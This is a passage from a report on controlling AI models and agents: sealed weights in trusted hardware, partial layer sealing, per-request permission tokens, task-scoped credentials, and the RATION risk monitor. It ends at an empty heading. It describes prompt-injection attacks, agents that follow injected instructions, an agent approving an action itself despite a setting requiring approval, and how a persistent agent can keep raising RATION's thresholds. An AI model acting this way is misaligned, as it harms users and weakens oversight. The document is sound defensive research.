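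1. The developer encrypts the weights, prepares the approved software and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The hospital starts that software in a TEE on its server.
3. A key service sends a fresh random number, and the hardware returns a signed report that includes it, so nobody can reuse an old report.
4. The service compares the report with the policy and refuses if anything doesn't match.
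5. If everything matches, the service sends the key to the TEE, which decrypts the weights in its own memory and starts answering questions.

The developer doesn't see the hospital's questions or the answers, and the hospital doesn't see the weights.

Attestation also lets the developer require a guardrail filter that the operator of an ordinary download could leave out. If the filter is part of the approved software in a TEE, removing it changes the attestation report, and the key service does not release the key. The filter can therefore protect other people from misuse by the operator, even on the operator's own machine.

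This protection slows models only slightly on recent hardware. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) puts the slowdown below 7% for a Llama model with 8 billion weights and near zero for one with 70 billion. *From Models to Services* (2026) attributes most of the remaining slowdown to encrypted transfers between the main processor and the graphics processor. Companies have begun to sell such systems. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists Dell and SpaceXAI among the firms using the technology to protect models on customers' premises.

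### Expiry and refusal to renew

With an expiring licence, the approved software could hold the key for 30 days, then erase it along with the decrypted weights and request a new key from the key service. The hospital can't substitute a version that skips this step, because the altered software would fail attestation. But the software needs a clock that the hospital can't turn back.

If the developer decides on day 10 that the hospital should lose access, it refuses the next renewal and the model stops on day 30. A one-day licence would cut the longest delay to a day, but a brief fault in the key service could then stop the hospital's work. Saltzer and Schroeder raised the same problem about withdrawing a file while someone is using it. With a time limit, the user at least knows when the interruption might come.

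The developer would have less evidence to act on than the provider of a hosted model, because it would never see the prompts. It could still learn that a biosafety certificate had lapsed, that a customer faced criminal charges or that attestation kept failing on one machine. If the customer agreed, the approved software could also check for misuse inside the TEE and send the developer only a warning. All of this is a plausible extension of the key-release procedure, but there seems to be no public account of a developer refusing renewal because of a risk signal.

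Renewal can work without the internet. In NVIDIA's procedure, the developer can place the keys and the policy in a key service on the customer's premises. This suits a closed network like the one in Hokkaido, but the developer then has to get policy changes into that network. If the hospital's staff administer the key service, they might refuse to install a policy that cuts them off. A licence that expires unless the developer supplies a signed renewal would be safer for the developer, and someone could carry the renewal in on a disk. The Bonn hospital could instead allow a connection to one approved address.

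The developer cannot withdraw access from a machine that stays offline and holds a permanent key. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes tying licensed weights to one device so that nobody can move them to another. That would limit copying, but the licence would also need an end date to make access revocable.

### Sealing two layers out of eighty

Full sealing makes it hard for the hospital to adapt the model to its own reports. In *A Middle Path for On-Premises LLM Deployment*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) propose SOLID, a method that seals only a few layers and lets the customer fine-tune the rest. They proposed it partly because running a whole large model inside a TEE was too slow. That is much less true with recent graphics processors, but customers still need to adapt the model.

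SOLID seals the layers that process the text first. Earlier designs often sealed the last layer, but Huang and colleagues found that an attacker could rebuild it fairly easily. They also proved that, in a simplified model with infinitely many layers, an imperfect copy of a sufficiently early layer makes the model produce the same output for every word.

To choose how many layers to seal, SOLID replaces the first layer with random weights and measures the model's prediction error, then does the same with the first two layers, and so on. It stops when the error reaches 95% of what it would be if every layer were random. This avoids running a full copying attack for each option.

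The attacker in the experiments knows the model's design, has all the open weights, and can see both the final answers and the numbers that leave the sealed part. The attacker puts random weights in place of the sealed layers and trains the result on 51,000 of the model's answers. Huang and colleagues measure success by the distillation ratio:

distillation ratio = copy's test score / original model's test score

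The original 70-billion-weight version of Llama 2 scored 63.1% on MMLU and the copy scored 23.2%, a ratio of 0.37. This ratio overstates the copy's ability, because each MMLU question has four possible answers and guessing would score about 25%. On school mathematics problems, where guessing doesn't help, the copy scored almost zero. The table averages the ratio over 16 tests and shows how well the customer could fine-tune each version.

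| Sealed layers | Average distillation ratio | Medical score after fine-tuning | Mathematics score after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Not needed; the attacker has the model | 63.4 | 64.1 |
| Last two of 80 | 75% | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| First two of 80 | 22% | 62.7 | 62.4 |
| All 80 | 23% | 53.7 | 53.2 |

Sealing the first two layers, about 2.5% of the model, resisted this attack as well as sealing everything. The customer's scores were only a point or two lower than with an open model. In the last row, the customer can't fine-tune at all, so the scores are those of the original model. A developer could allow some fine-tuning inside the TEE, which would make full sealing less restrictive than the table suggests.

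With one layer of the 7-billion-weight Llama 2 sealed, more data barely helped the attacker. Increasing the training set from 51,000 to 500,000 examples raised the average ratio from 25.3% to 25.8%. The gain was larger with only the last layer sealed, where the ratio rose from 86.5% to 96.9%.

Sealing more layers than necessary made fine-tuning less effective. When Huang and colleagues sealed the first five layers of the same model instead of only the first, its mathematics score after fine-tuning fell from 29% to about 22%. The best place for the seal varied between models. Any of roughly the first 14 layers worked in that model, but in Phi-2, a smaller one, only the first pair did. In a model with 350 million weights, sealing the middle layers gave the best protection, and SOLID's method of choosing where to place the seal failed.

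These results are strong evidence that the open layers give little help to an attacker who replaces the sealed weights with random ones, but weaker evidence that sealing would stop a resourceful thief. A fully sealed model looks safe in this test partly because the attacker must train 70 billion random weights on a tiny dataset. A real attacker would more likely start from a good open-weight model and train it on the sealed model's answers. The licensed machine could supply those answers day and night, with no provider to notice. An attacker facing SOLID might also try the first layers of a related public model instead of random ones.

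The experiments ran on ordinary graphics processors and measured copying and fine-tuning, not speed in a TEE. The published slowdown of under 7% applies to whole models on protected graphics processors. A design that passes data between a sealed part and an open part for every word could be faster or slower. *DistilLock* (2025) instead sends scrambled weights to an ordinary processor so that the TEE doesn't have to do all the computation.

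### Copying and misuse are different problems

SOLID does much less to protect other people than to protect the developer's property, because customers who can fine-tune the model can also remove its refusals. A fraudster with a valid licence could do this by retraining the 78 open layers and leaving the two sealed ones alone. Huang and colleagues tried a milder attack, automatically written jailbreak prompts, on the 7-billion-weight model sealed with SOLID, and it succeeded 26.5% of the time. They acknowledge that the method offers limited protection against misuse.

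The guardrail is weaker too. The developer can still require a filter inside the TEE, but the final answer comes from layers that the customer runs outside it, so the filter could check the question but not the answer.

Partial sealing still lets the developer revoke access. If the developer stops renewing the key, the first two layers become unavailable, and the other 78 are nearly useless alone. A developer worried about misuse could therefore combine SOLID with identity checks before issuing a licence, though it would learn little about what happens afterwards. Full sealing is the better choice for a dangerous ability, and partial sealing for an expensive model that is not especially dangerous.

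### OML: permission for every request

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) sets a more ambitious goal: anyone could download the model and run it locally, but each request would need the owner's permission. The name stands for open-access, monetizable and loyal.

The user would first compute h(x), a short code derived from the request x, and send it to the owner. The owner would use a secret key k to return a permission token

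p = σ(h(x), k)

where σ is the procedure for making tokens. The model would give a good answer only if it received both x and the matching p. A token for one request would not work for another, and the owner could stop issuing them at once. But the user would need a connection for every request. If the code concealed the request, the owner would also be approving something it couldn't read, so the token could establish who was asking but not whether the question was dangerous.

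The difficult part is making the model depend on the token. If a program only checks the token before running the model, an attacker can delete the check. Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to prevent this.

| Approach | How it would enforce permission | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscation | Tangles the check into the model's calculations | Usable now, but a skilled attacker may undo it |
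| TEE | Checks the token in protected hardware before running the model | Practical on recent graphics processors |
| Homomorphic encryption | Runs the model on encrypted data; only the owner can decrypt the answer | Typically 1,000 to 100,000 times slower |
| Hybrid | Protects a small core strongly and obfuscates the rest | Proposed |
| OML 1.0 | Detects unauthorised use afterwards | Built and tested |

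Cheng and colleagues wrote that trusted execution environments (TEEs) could not yet handle models with billions of weights, but newer hardware can. Homomorphic encryption would remove the need to trust a chip maker, but in Cheng and colleagues' design the model's owner decrypts every answer, which a hospital could hardly accept.

They also proved that no design can be perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because the answers eventually reveal what the model does. Owners would therefore have to cap the number of answers. In their formula, halving the error a copier will tolerate quadruples the number of answers sufficient to make the copy.

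OML 1.0, the version they built, doesn't block anything. The owner trains secret questions and distinctive answers, called fingerprints, into the model. Companies that host it sign a licence, put down a deposit and report every use. Inspectors then send the secret questions to public services. If a service gives the distinctive answer but has no record of permission for that request, its operator loses the deposit. If a company hides a share a of its requests, the chance that n independent checks catch it is

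1 − (1 − a)^n

OML 1.0 is a way to collect payment from legitimate companies. Fifty checks would have a 99.5% chance of catching a company that hid 10% of its requests. A model with about 7 billion weights could hold around 1,000 fingerprints with almost no loss of accuracy, and many survived ordinary fine-tuning. But an inspector can't query a model on a private server, and a fraudster would never pay a deposit. The version that would refuse an unauthorised request is still a proposal.

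### Weak points in the hardware

Everyone who relies on a TEE has to trust the chip maker. Someone who stole the chip maker's signing keys could forge a report and obtain the weights without any protected hardware. The customer depends on the chip maker too, because the report is the customer's evidence that the software hasn't changed.

Researchers have known for years about several classes of weakness, including side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from indirect signs such as timing or power use, and transient-execution attacks, which exploit traces of work that a processor begins early and then discards. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists side channels, physical attacks, a compromised key administrator, and flaws in the approved software as outside its system's protection.

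The exclusion of physical attacks matters more here than in a cloud. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* distinguishes the model's owner, the data's owner and the company that provides the computers. A cloud company guards its buildings and would lose customers if its staff tampered with the chips. When the hospital runs the sealed model itself, it both owns the data and provides the computers. A dishonest customer in the same position could spend months studying the machine in private. One successful attack would be enough, because weights that leave the TEE become ordinary files that nobody can revoke.

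Protected hardware is therefore a reasonable barrier against staff, opportunistic thieves and most companies, but a doubtful one against a government or a rich criminal group. A developer would be unwise to rely on the chip alone when shipping its most dangerous model to unvetted customers.

The hospital also takes a risk, because it may not be able to inspect the software it runs. NVIDIA suggests source review or an outside audit when the software handles sensitive data. The hospital can also keep its own network barriers around the TEE to stop a faulty or malicious program from sending patient records out.

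### When the vendor can switch the model off

An order like the one that cut off Fable 5 in June could stop a sealed model from running on the hospital's own server when its licence next came up for renewal. The vendor could also go bankrupt, raise its price or retire the model to sell a newer one.

An outage might also be accidental. NVIDIA's *Workload and Model Lifecycle* warns that changes to the measured software can change the decision to release the key. If the hospital installed an urgent security update before the developer had approved it, the model might not restart. Withholding the key follows the principle of fail-safe defaults, but it would leave the radiology department without the model while patients waited.

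A contract could reduce these harms by limiting the grounds for refusal, requiring notice except in emergencies and giving the customer a right of appeal. The developer could also leave a spare key with an independent trustee, who would release it if the company closed. But each of these measures slows revocation or lets someone else undo it. A long grace period seems clearly right for a model that summarises reports. If the model can help design a virus, the hospital should expect a short licence and keep a less capable open-weight model as a backup.

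### What remains of openness

Partial sealing keeps some of the benefits of open weights, but mostly those that don't depend on independence from the vendor.

| Benefit of open weights | First layers sealed | Whole model sealed |
|---|---|---|
| Data stay on the premises | Kept | Kept |
| Fine-tuning | Mostly kept | Only if the approved software allows it |
| Study of the model's internal workings | Possible for the open layers | Lost without the developer's help |
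| Keeping one tested version for years | Depends on renewal | Depends on renewal |
| Passing an improved version to others | They need a licence too | Lost |
| Free choice of hardware | Sealed layers need a TEE | Whole model needs a TEE |

Outside researchers could still examine and alter most of a partly sealed model, which is far more than a hosted service usually allows. But they would need the vendor's continuing permission to run it, and a vendor might refuse to renew the licence of a researcher who published embarrassing results.

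Whether sealing the weights is an improvement depends on what the developer would otherwise have done. If the developer would have offered only a hosted model, a sealed version greatly helps a hospital that can't send its data out. If the developer would have published the weights, the hospital loses its independence, and a criminal can still download a rival's open model.

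## Agent permissions limited to the task at hand

An operator can limit what a model can reach without changing its abilities. An agent that knows how to write a fraudulent email can't send one without access to a mail server. The model only produces text. When that text contains a tool call, separate software either blocks the call or carries it out, using the credential (a password, access token or certificate) that the mail server or database requires.

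In Hokkaido, the server gives each version of the assistant a fixed set of tools, whatever the user asks. Many companies go further and give an agent every credential its role might need, so an agent summarising a manual also has the password to the customer database. Task-based scoping supplies only the credentials for the current task and removes them afterwards.

The case for limiting an agent's permissions is that it can't misuse a credential it doesn't have. A monitor has to recognise an attack, and a capable agent may find one that the monitor misses. But an agent without the database password can't log in to the database, however well it reasons and whether it tries because of a hidden instruction, an error or an unwanted goal. Withholding a credential or tool achieves little, though, if the agent can reach the same resource another way, such as by reading a password that an administrator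 left in a file or by running code on a machine with an open network connection.

### Role, task and policy

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that works out a new set of permissions for each task. The setting was a fictional software company with six departments and 15 possible permissions, such as reading the database, running code or emailing people outside the company. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

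1. A fixed table sets a ceiling for each role, listing the most that an agent in that department may have.
2. A classifier reads the employee's request and predicts which permissions the task needs.
3. Rules drawn from company policy remove dangerous combinations.

Noyan's earlier paper, *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026), gives the example of an engineer who asks for a summary of an internal wiki page. The engineering ceiling includes a dozen other tools, but the agent receives permission only to read the wiki.

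The policy rules address what Simon Willison calls the lethal trifecta: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. A prompt injection needs all three to steal data. One rule therefore removes web access from any agent that can read the database, except in the data department, whose normal work requires both.

The classifier is separate from the agent, which never declares what it needs, so a hijacked agent can't request more access. However, someone who can alter the request can mislead the classifier. For example, an employee might paste in an outsider's email that contains a false reason for needing the database. Noyan argues that, at worst, the agent would then get all the permissions its role allows, except prohibited combinations.

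### How often the permissions were wrong

A language model wrote 600 requests, and a separate run labelled each with the fewest permissions it required. A human expert checked 60 of them. Noyan used 500 requests for training and the other 100 for testing.

The main classifier was RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million weights, small enough for a company to run on its own server. Noyan compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger hosted model that was given instructions and six examples, and with a simple method based on word frequencies.

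| Classifier | Tasks denied a permission they needed | Tasks given a permission they didn't need |
|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 43% | 33% |
| RoBERTa-large | 21% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11% | 42% |

Before the experiment, Noyan decided that a classifier would be fit for real use only if fewer than 10% of tasks lost a needed permission and average precision (the share of granted permissions that tasks needed) was at least 0.90. No setting of any classifier met both conditions. Replacing the classifier's decision about external email with a fixed list of approved cases reduced RoBERTa's share of tasks that lost a needed permission from 21% to 18%, still above the 10% limit. If a fifth of requests stalled in a hospital, staff would soon ask for broad permissions again.

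The security benefit was large all the same. Noyan gave each permission a weight of 3, 2 or 1 according to its risk. With four high-risk permissions, eight medium and three low, an agent holding all of them has an exposure of

4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31

The role ceilings alone removed 27.9% of this exposure on average, and the full system removed 84.4%. In an unweighted count, an agent kept about 11.5 of the 15 permissions under the role ceilings alone and about 2.4 under the full system.

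The 84.4% figure also counts the removal of permissions that the task needed, so a system that withheld every permission would score 100%. All 600 requests were honest, so the result measures how much a hijacked agent could reach but not how well the classifier would resist attempts to fool it.

The policy rules removed nothing further because the classifier's choices never contained a forbidden combination. When Noyan removed the classifier, the rules reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments but blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't need both tools in the forbidden pair. They lost one tool only because the role ceiling included the other. Applying the rule only when an agent tries to use the second tool should avoid most of these errors, but nobody has tested this version.

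Some tasks also change as the agent works. An agent investigating a software bug may start by reading the bug report, then need the source code, and then need to run it. These needs aren't all clear from the original request, so a system that can't adjust the limits during the task must either interrupt the work or grant too much access at the start.

Even a complete description of a task may not determine a single "least privilege" for it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) describes a task in Microsoft's software that either of two permissions would allow, and neither permission is narrower than the other.

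### Scheduling one meeting

Noyan's 15 permissions mostly cover whole tools, which is too coarse for many tasks. OAuth, the usual standard for letting one program act on a user's account with another service, has the same problem. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) points out that an ordinary OAuth scope can let an agent make transfers but can't limit the agent to sending $100 to Bob. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) proposes that a task's permission specify the operations, objects, recipients and period it covers, and how far the agent may pass it on.

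Suppose a doctor at the invented hospital asks the agent to find half an hour next week for a meeting with the head pharmacist and the ward manager about a new discharge form. The agent could do this with five permissions.

| Permission | Scope | Expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Look up staff addresses | The pharmacist and the ward manager | After both lookups |
| See free and busy times | The three people's calendars for next week, without titles or notes | When the agent books the meeting, or after 15 minutes |
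| Create an event | One half-hour event next week in the doctor's calendar | After one use, or after 15 minutes |
| Send invitations | One to each colleague, with standard wording and no attachments | After both are sent, or after 15 minutes |
| See replies | "Accepted" or "declined", for this event only | When both colleagues have answered, or when the meeting starts |

The agent has no access to the doctor's inbox or patient records, and it can't move existing appointments. If no time suits everyone, it has to ask the doctor what to do.

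Showing the agent only "busy from 10 to 11" in place of the titles of other events protects privacy and also keeps the agent from reading malicious instructions in those titles. An outsider could put such an instruction in the title of an invitation sent to the pharmacist, and an agent that read the whole calendar would read it too.

The agent can still make mistakes within these limits, such as choosing an inconvenient time. Enforcing the limit of one event also requires the calendar software to keep count. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) describes a pilot in which an agent with a fixed scope made the same legitimate payment twice. The scope allowed the payment but didn't record that the agent had already made it.

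### Passing on part of the authority

The scheduling agent might ask another agent, run by the hospital's facilities department, to book a room. If it handed over its own credentials, the room agent could then see three people's calendars and send invitations.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes that an agent delegating part of its task should pass on only the authority that part requires. It would issue a token that grants a more restricted version of its own access. In the paper's example, the token gives a second agent read-only access to one project's folder in a Google Drive account. If the second agent delegates part of its work to a third, it can add restrictions but can't remove any.

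*Bounded Agents* (2026) expresses this rule mathematically. A scope S has four parts: the permitted resources R, actions A and classes of data D, and the prohibited combinations of actions X. Delegation combines two scopes as follows:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The combined scope allows only what both scopes allow and prohibits every combination that either prohibits. Suppose the scheduling agent may read and create entries in the staff and room calendars, and the room agent's usual role lets it read, create and cancel entries in the room and catering calendars. For this job, the room agent may only read and create entries in the room calendar. It can't cancel another department's booking, although its usual role allows that.

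Tomašev and colleagues would also require some agents to get outside approval before they delegate anything, because an agent that is good at scheduling may be a poor judge of whether another agent is trustworthy. If monitoring software flags suspicious behaviour, the system should cancel all active tokens along the delegation chain. This can work if the calendar service checks each token every time it is used.

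These are design proposals without experiments. In February, Tomašev and colleagues noted that the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, had no built-in way to restrict how a tool is used, for example to reading only. According to *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, by October MCP's guidance recommended starting with minimal permissions and requesting more when necessary.

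A narrow token also doesn't limit what one agent tells another. If the scheduling agent wrote a patient's name in its request for a room, the room agent would learn the name without access to any records.

### Frequent prompts or opaque reviewers

Someone or something has to decide which permissions a user wants to grant. The user's request is a poor substitute for an explicit decision because natural language can be misunderstood, is vulnerable to prompt injection, and is hard to audit, as *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) argues.

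*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) reviewed 21 proposed systems that let individual users influence an agent's permissions. Twelve of them reduced the work of setting permissions, 11 described permissions in a formal language, and 12 enforced them predictably, without relying on an AI model's judgement. No system did all three. Only six clearly let users change or withdraw a permission later.

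In May and June 2026, Michael and Roesner also tested five commercial agents, mostly by connecting them to an email account or a folder and trying each setting.

| Agent | What the tests found |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT, chat mode | Asked the user to approve every action that needed permission, with no way to approve in advance |
| ChatGPT, agent mode | Offered no permission settings for its remote browser, and opened Gmail without asking |
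| Claude | Asked by default, but sometimes approved an action itself under the "Needs approval" setting |
| Claude Cowork | Asked for access to folders, but gave users no way to withdraw it from an old session |
| Codex | Asked by default, with an optional AI reviewer that applied to every tool in the session |

Claude automatically approved creating an email draft, which is far less serious than sending an email. But the user had chosen a setting that appeared to require Claude to ask first, and could turn off the automatic reviewer only by blocking the tool. Michael and Roesner reproduced the behaviour at least three times and reported it to Anthropic in July. These products change quickly, so the details may already be out of date.

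Agents are likely to keep facing a choice between repeatedly asking the user for permission and leaving the decision to another AI model. Users who are asked repeatedly get tired of the questions and begin to approve them without reading. If another model decides, the user can't see its reasons, and an attacker might influence its judgement. Michael and Roesner found that the commercial agents tended towards one extreme or the other.

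Answering five separate prompts could take longer than arranging the doctor's meeting by hand. A sensible compromise would be to show the user the list of permissions once, in plain language, and ask again only if the agent needs something outside it. This works for a task with predictable steps, but less well for one like the software fault.

### Predicting what the user would choose

Software could also learn a user's preferences and answer some of the prompts. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, asked 205 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. Each answered 20 questions about sharing data with tools for work, health, finance and other purposes. They could always share the data, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. A quarter of the questions included data that the tool didn't need.

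The researchers then built a predictor from a language model. They gave it some of a person's earlier decisions, details such as age and attitude to privacy, and recommendations based on people who had made similar choices. They tested it on 7,563 "always" and "never" answers from 181 participants.

The predictor was right 85.1% of the time. People had agreed to share the data in 69% of these cases, so a program that always predicted yes would have scored 69%. The predictor scored only 66.9% without any of a person's earlier decisions, but 77.7% with decisions from one to four requests.

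It shared 15.2% of the data that people had refused to share and withheld 14.8% of the data that they had agreed to share. Wu and colleagues could raise its accuracy to 94.4% by using only its most confident predictions, but these covered just 25.9% of the requests, so the user would still have to answer about three-quarters of them.

Accuracy also depended on the tool and the data. It was 92% for calendars, which is encouraging for the doctor's meeting, but 76.4% for text messages and online file storage. For payment details it fell to 59.1%, mostly because the predictor was too cautious. The test left out every answer that applied only to that one occasion, and people may have been least certain about those.

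A more basic problem is that users' choices are a poor guide to what a task needs. When participants wrongly believed that a tool needed a piece of data, they agreed to share it about 78% of the time. A predictor that perfectly copied their choices would also share too much. It would be safer to first work out which permissions the task needs, then let the predictor decide only which of those to ask the user about.

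### What this means for open-weight models

An operator can limit any model's credentials in this way, even without knowing anything about the model's training. Hagverdiyev tested this on five small open-weight models, with 3 to 8 billion weights, running on a local computer. The models had simulated tools for files, calendars, email and payments. In each of 128 scenarios, a model read material containing a malicious instruction and then chose its next action. Hagverdiyev submitted the same request with a broad credential and with credentials limited to the task, so that random variation in the model's choices couldn't explain the difference in results.

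Across 6,374 valid decisions, the models chose an action outside the user's task 2,054 times. With the broad credential, 1,649 of these actions went through, and the rest failed for other reasons. The instructions misled some models much more easily than others. With this credential, harmful actions followed 8.9% of decisions by the 4-billion-weight version of Qwen3 and 37.8% of those by the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1. With the limited credentials, none of the 2,054 actions went through from any model, and the limits blocked no tool request that the task allowed.

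Hagverdiyev acknowledges that a correctly enforced permission list should produce a score of zero. People wrote these lists by hand for simple tasks, whereas Noyan had a classifier choose the permissions and found that it often chose wrongly. Enforcing a good list seems to be much easier than writing one automatically for every request.

The hospital could therefore run an open-weight model that it doesn't fully trust. If someone had trained the model to request patient files in response to a hidden trigger, the record system would refuse the request unless the current task allowed access.

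A malicious operator, such as the fraudster from the earlier example, can leave these limits out, but other people's systems can still refuse the fraudster's agent. The hospital's record system requires a credential no matter which model makes the request, and narrow credentials limit the damage if the fraudster steals one. A stolen token from the doctor's meeting would work for only a few minutes and reveal only when three people are busy next week, whereas a stolen email password could expose years of messages. These checks don't help when the fraudster needs nothing from the hospital, such as when the agent writes malware on the fraudster's own computer.

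## RATION: agent permissions that follow accumulated risk

An agent can do harm by repeating a permitted step too many times. In Hagverdiyev's pilot, the scope allowed a payment but did not record that the agent had already made it. Risk-based access control keeps a running total of the estimated risk of each access and compares it with a limit.

### Tokens for reading secrets

The idea came from the management of secret documents. In 2004 the JASON group, a panel of scientists that advises the US government, reviewed the classification system for the Pentagon. According to the Washington Times (2004), it concluded that the rules, which dated from the 1940s, were so unwieldy that frustrated soldiers often bypassed them. Some people underclassified documents to make them easier to carry between meetings. The group complained that nobody could adjust "the knob that governs the trade-off between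 security and operational needs".

JASON proposed charging tokens for each access according to its risk. One token would equal the risk of letting an average person with Secret clearance read one document on screen for a day. Showing someone a document once on a secure screen would require fewer tokens than handing over a paper copy, because it is less risky. An organisation could cap the total harm it expected to suffer by limiting the number of tokens it issued.

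Researchers at IBM and the US Department of Defense worked this out in more detail. Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*, define the risk r of an access as

r = probability of damage × value of damage

With a total limit B, the general rule is to allow access number n only if

r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ ≤ B

Their own version adds a soft and a hard boundary. The system allows any access whose risk is below the soft boundary and refuses any whose risk is above the hard one. In between, it allows the access but deducts the risk above the soft boundary from the user's risk budget, which works like a credit limit.

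One of their examples is a fund manager who occasionally needs a brokerage's secret data about a single company. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leak would cost $1 million and the manager has a 10% chance of leaking the data deliberately and a 5% chance of leaking it accidentally. The combined probability is 0.10 + 0.05 − 0.10 × 0.05 = 0.145, so the risk is $145,000. With a soft boundary of $100,000, the manager is charged the $45,000 above it. A budget of $200,000 covers four such accesses but not a fifth. In a market crisis, the brokerage could raise both boundaries to widen everyone's access at once, which is the adjustment JASON wanted.

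The manager could repeat an access with a risk of $99,000 any number of times without using any of their budget. Cheng and colleagues say the organisation's total risk always stays below the sum of everyone's budgets, but this can only be true of the risk counted against those budgets.

### Why few organisations adopted it

In *Trading in Risk*, Molloy, Cheng and Rohatgi (2007) proposed a market in which employees could buy and sell risk tokens. One objection they anticipated was that nobody can measure the probability that a person will leak a document. They replied that every access rule depends on such guesses, and that a cap on tokens still holds when the guesses are poor. But the cap limits only tokens, so if the estimates are too low, the actual harm can be much greater than the organisation intended to accept.

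Administrators would also no longer be able to say for certain whether a particular employee may read a particular file, as they can under ordinary rules. With tokens, the answer is at best "probably", because it depends on how many the employee has left. If tokens were traded in a market, employees could also hoard them, and a spy could buy them with outside money. In simulations, the market balanced risk and benefit better than central allocation, but Molloy and colleagues assumed that employees behave rationally.

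Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, describe later schemes whose designers worried that budgeting would burden users and that people might rush to spend leftover credit before it expired. Du, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026), in *RATION*, favour the explanation that such schemes were adopted slowly because ordinary roles and permissions worked reasonably well for people. They argue that this explanation no longer holds for agents.

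### Why agents are different

Access rules for people often grant more power than the job needs. They rely on most employees being honest, on the rest fearing an audit, and on everyone working at human speed. An agent has no career that an audit could threaten, and it can make hundreds of tool calls in a few minutes.

An attacker can also steer an agent through prompt injection. Parkinson and colleagues cite a reported case in which text planted in a public code repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish what it found.

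An injected instruction can cause harm without asking for anything forbidden. In one of Du and colleagues' examples, a planted log entry contains an instruction to restart a service, which the agent has permission to do. If the agent keeps restarting it, the service stays down, but a system that checks each action separately would approve every restart.

### How RATION sets its limits

RATION is a monitoring system for agents that researchers at the AI company Perplexity, Purdue University and Rutgers University described in October 2026. It combines limits that the user states with limits inferred from past work:

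1. A language model sorts past requests into categories, such as researching a trip and booking one.
2. For each category, the software lists the tools that agents used in past runs without attacks. These become the allowed tools.
3. It also records three quantities for each run: all tool calls, calls that change data or contact a third party (write actions, for short), and tokens of text processed. The threshold for each is the 95th percentile. With 100 past runs in order from lowest to highest, that is the value for the 95th run. With fewer than 20 runs, it is the highest value so far.
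4. When a new request arrives, a language model called the Provisioner chooses its category and extracts any limits that the user stated.
5. During the task, an ordinary program called the Risk Monitor checks each tool call before it takes effect.

If a request fits no category, the agent may use every tool, with the highest thresholds from any category. An unfamiliar request therefore gets the loosest limits, contrary to the principle of fail-safe defaults.

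| Rule | Source | Example | What the monitor does if a call breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted value | User's request | Email only the head pharmacist | Blocks the call |
| Limit per action | User's request | At most $200 per transfer | Blocks the call |
| Total limit | User's request | At most three emails | Blocks the call |
| Allowed tools | Past runs | Only calendar tools for scheduling | Blocks the call |
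| Threshold for calls, write actions or tokens | Past runs | Four write actions | Pauses the call and asks the agent to reconsider |

The Provisioner reads the user's request and the tool descriptions, but not the emails or web pages the agent later opens. An instruction hidden in an email therefore can't add a recipient to the permitted list. The monitor doesn't use a language model, so persuasive text can't get it to make an exception.

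RATION is simpler than the systems that inspired it. It doesn't estimate the probability or cost of damage, and it tracks each quantity separately instead of adding them into one risk score. This avoids the guesswork that made people sceptical of risk tokens. But it counts every write action equally, whether the agent saves a draft or deletes a patient's record.

### A price quote with hidden instructions

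In Du and colleagues' main example, a user asks an agent to process a request for a price quote and send an acknowledgement to a named person. The quote contains planted instructions to email it to an outside auditor and add the auditor to the system.

The agent reads the quote and tries to email the auditor. The monitor blocks the message because the user authorised only one recipient, and it returns the rule that the call broke. The agent continues with the attacker's other instructions until its write actions pass the threshold. The monitor then pauses the next call and prompts the agent to reread the user's request. The agent drops the attacker's task and finishes the user's.

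One intervention made it impossible for the agent to send the email, however many times it tried, while the pause worked because the agent changed its plan.

### How much room a persistent agent can gain

After each pause, RATION multiplies the threshold by 1.5. Suppose an agent starts with a threshold of four write actions. When it proposes a fifth, the monitor pauses the call and raises the threshold to six. If the agent proposes the same call again, it goes through, and so does a sixth. The monitor pauses the seventh and raises the threshold to nine.

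| Pauses so far | Threshold | Next write action that the monitor pauses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 5th |
| 1 | 6 | 7th |
| 2 | 9 | 10th |
| 3 | 13.5 | 14th |
| 10 | About 231 | 231st |

So an agent that persists can take more and more actions before each new pause. An agent that ignored ten pauses could take 230 write actions in a task that normally needs four, unless another rule stopped it. The thresholds for total calls and tokens would also cause pauses, but they rise in the same way.

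Du and colleagues raise the threshold to avoid interrupting the agent repeatedly at the same level of activity. This is reasonable for honest work, because a fixed cap at the 95th percentile would stop about 5% of ordinary tasks. But the message that accompanies a pause invites the agent to propose the call again if it is necessary, so the decision stays with a model that the attacker may have misled. Unlike JASON's tokens, which were meant to limit total harm, a threshold of this kind only serves as a reminder to the agent.

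RATION's tests ran without people present. In ordinary use, the system is expected to ask the user and show which quantity exceeded its threshold. A sensible version for the hospital would let the agent reconsider once and then call a person.

### Results on four benchmarks

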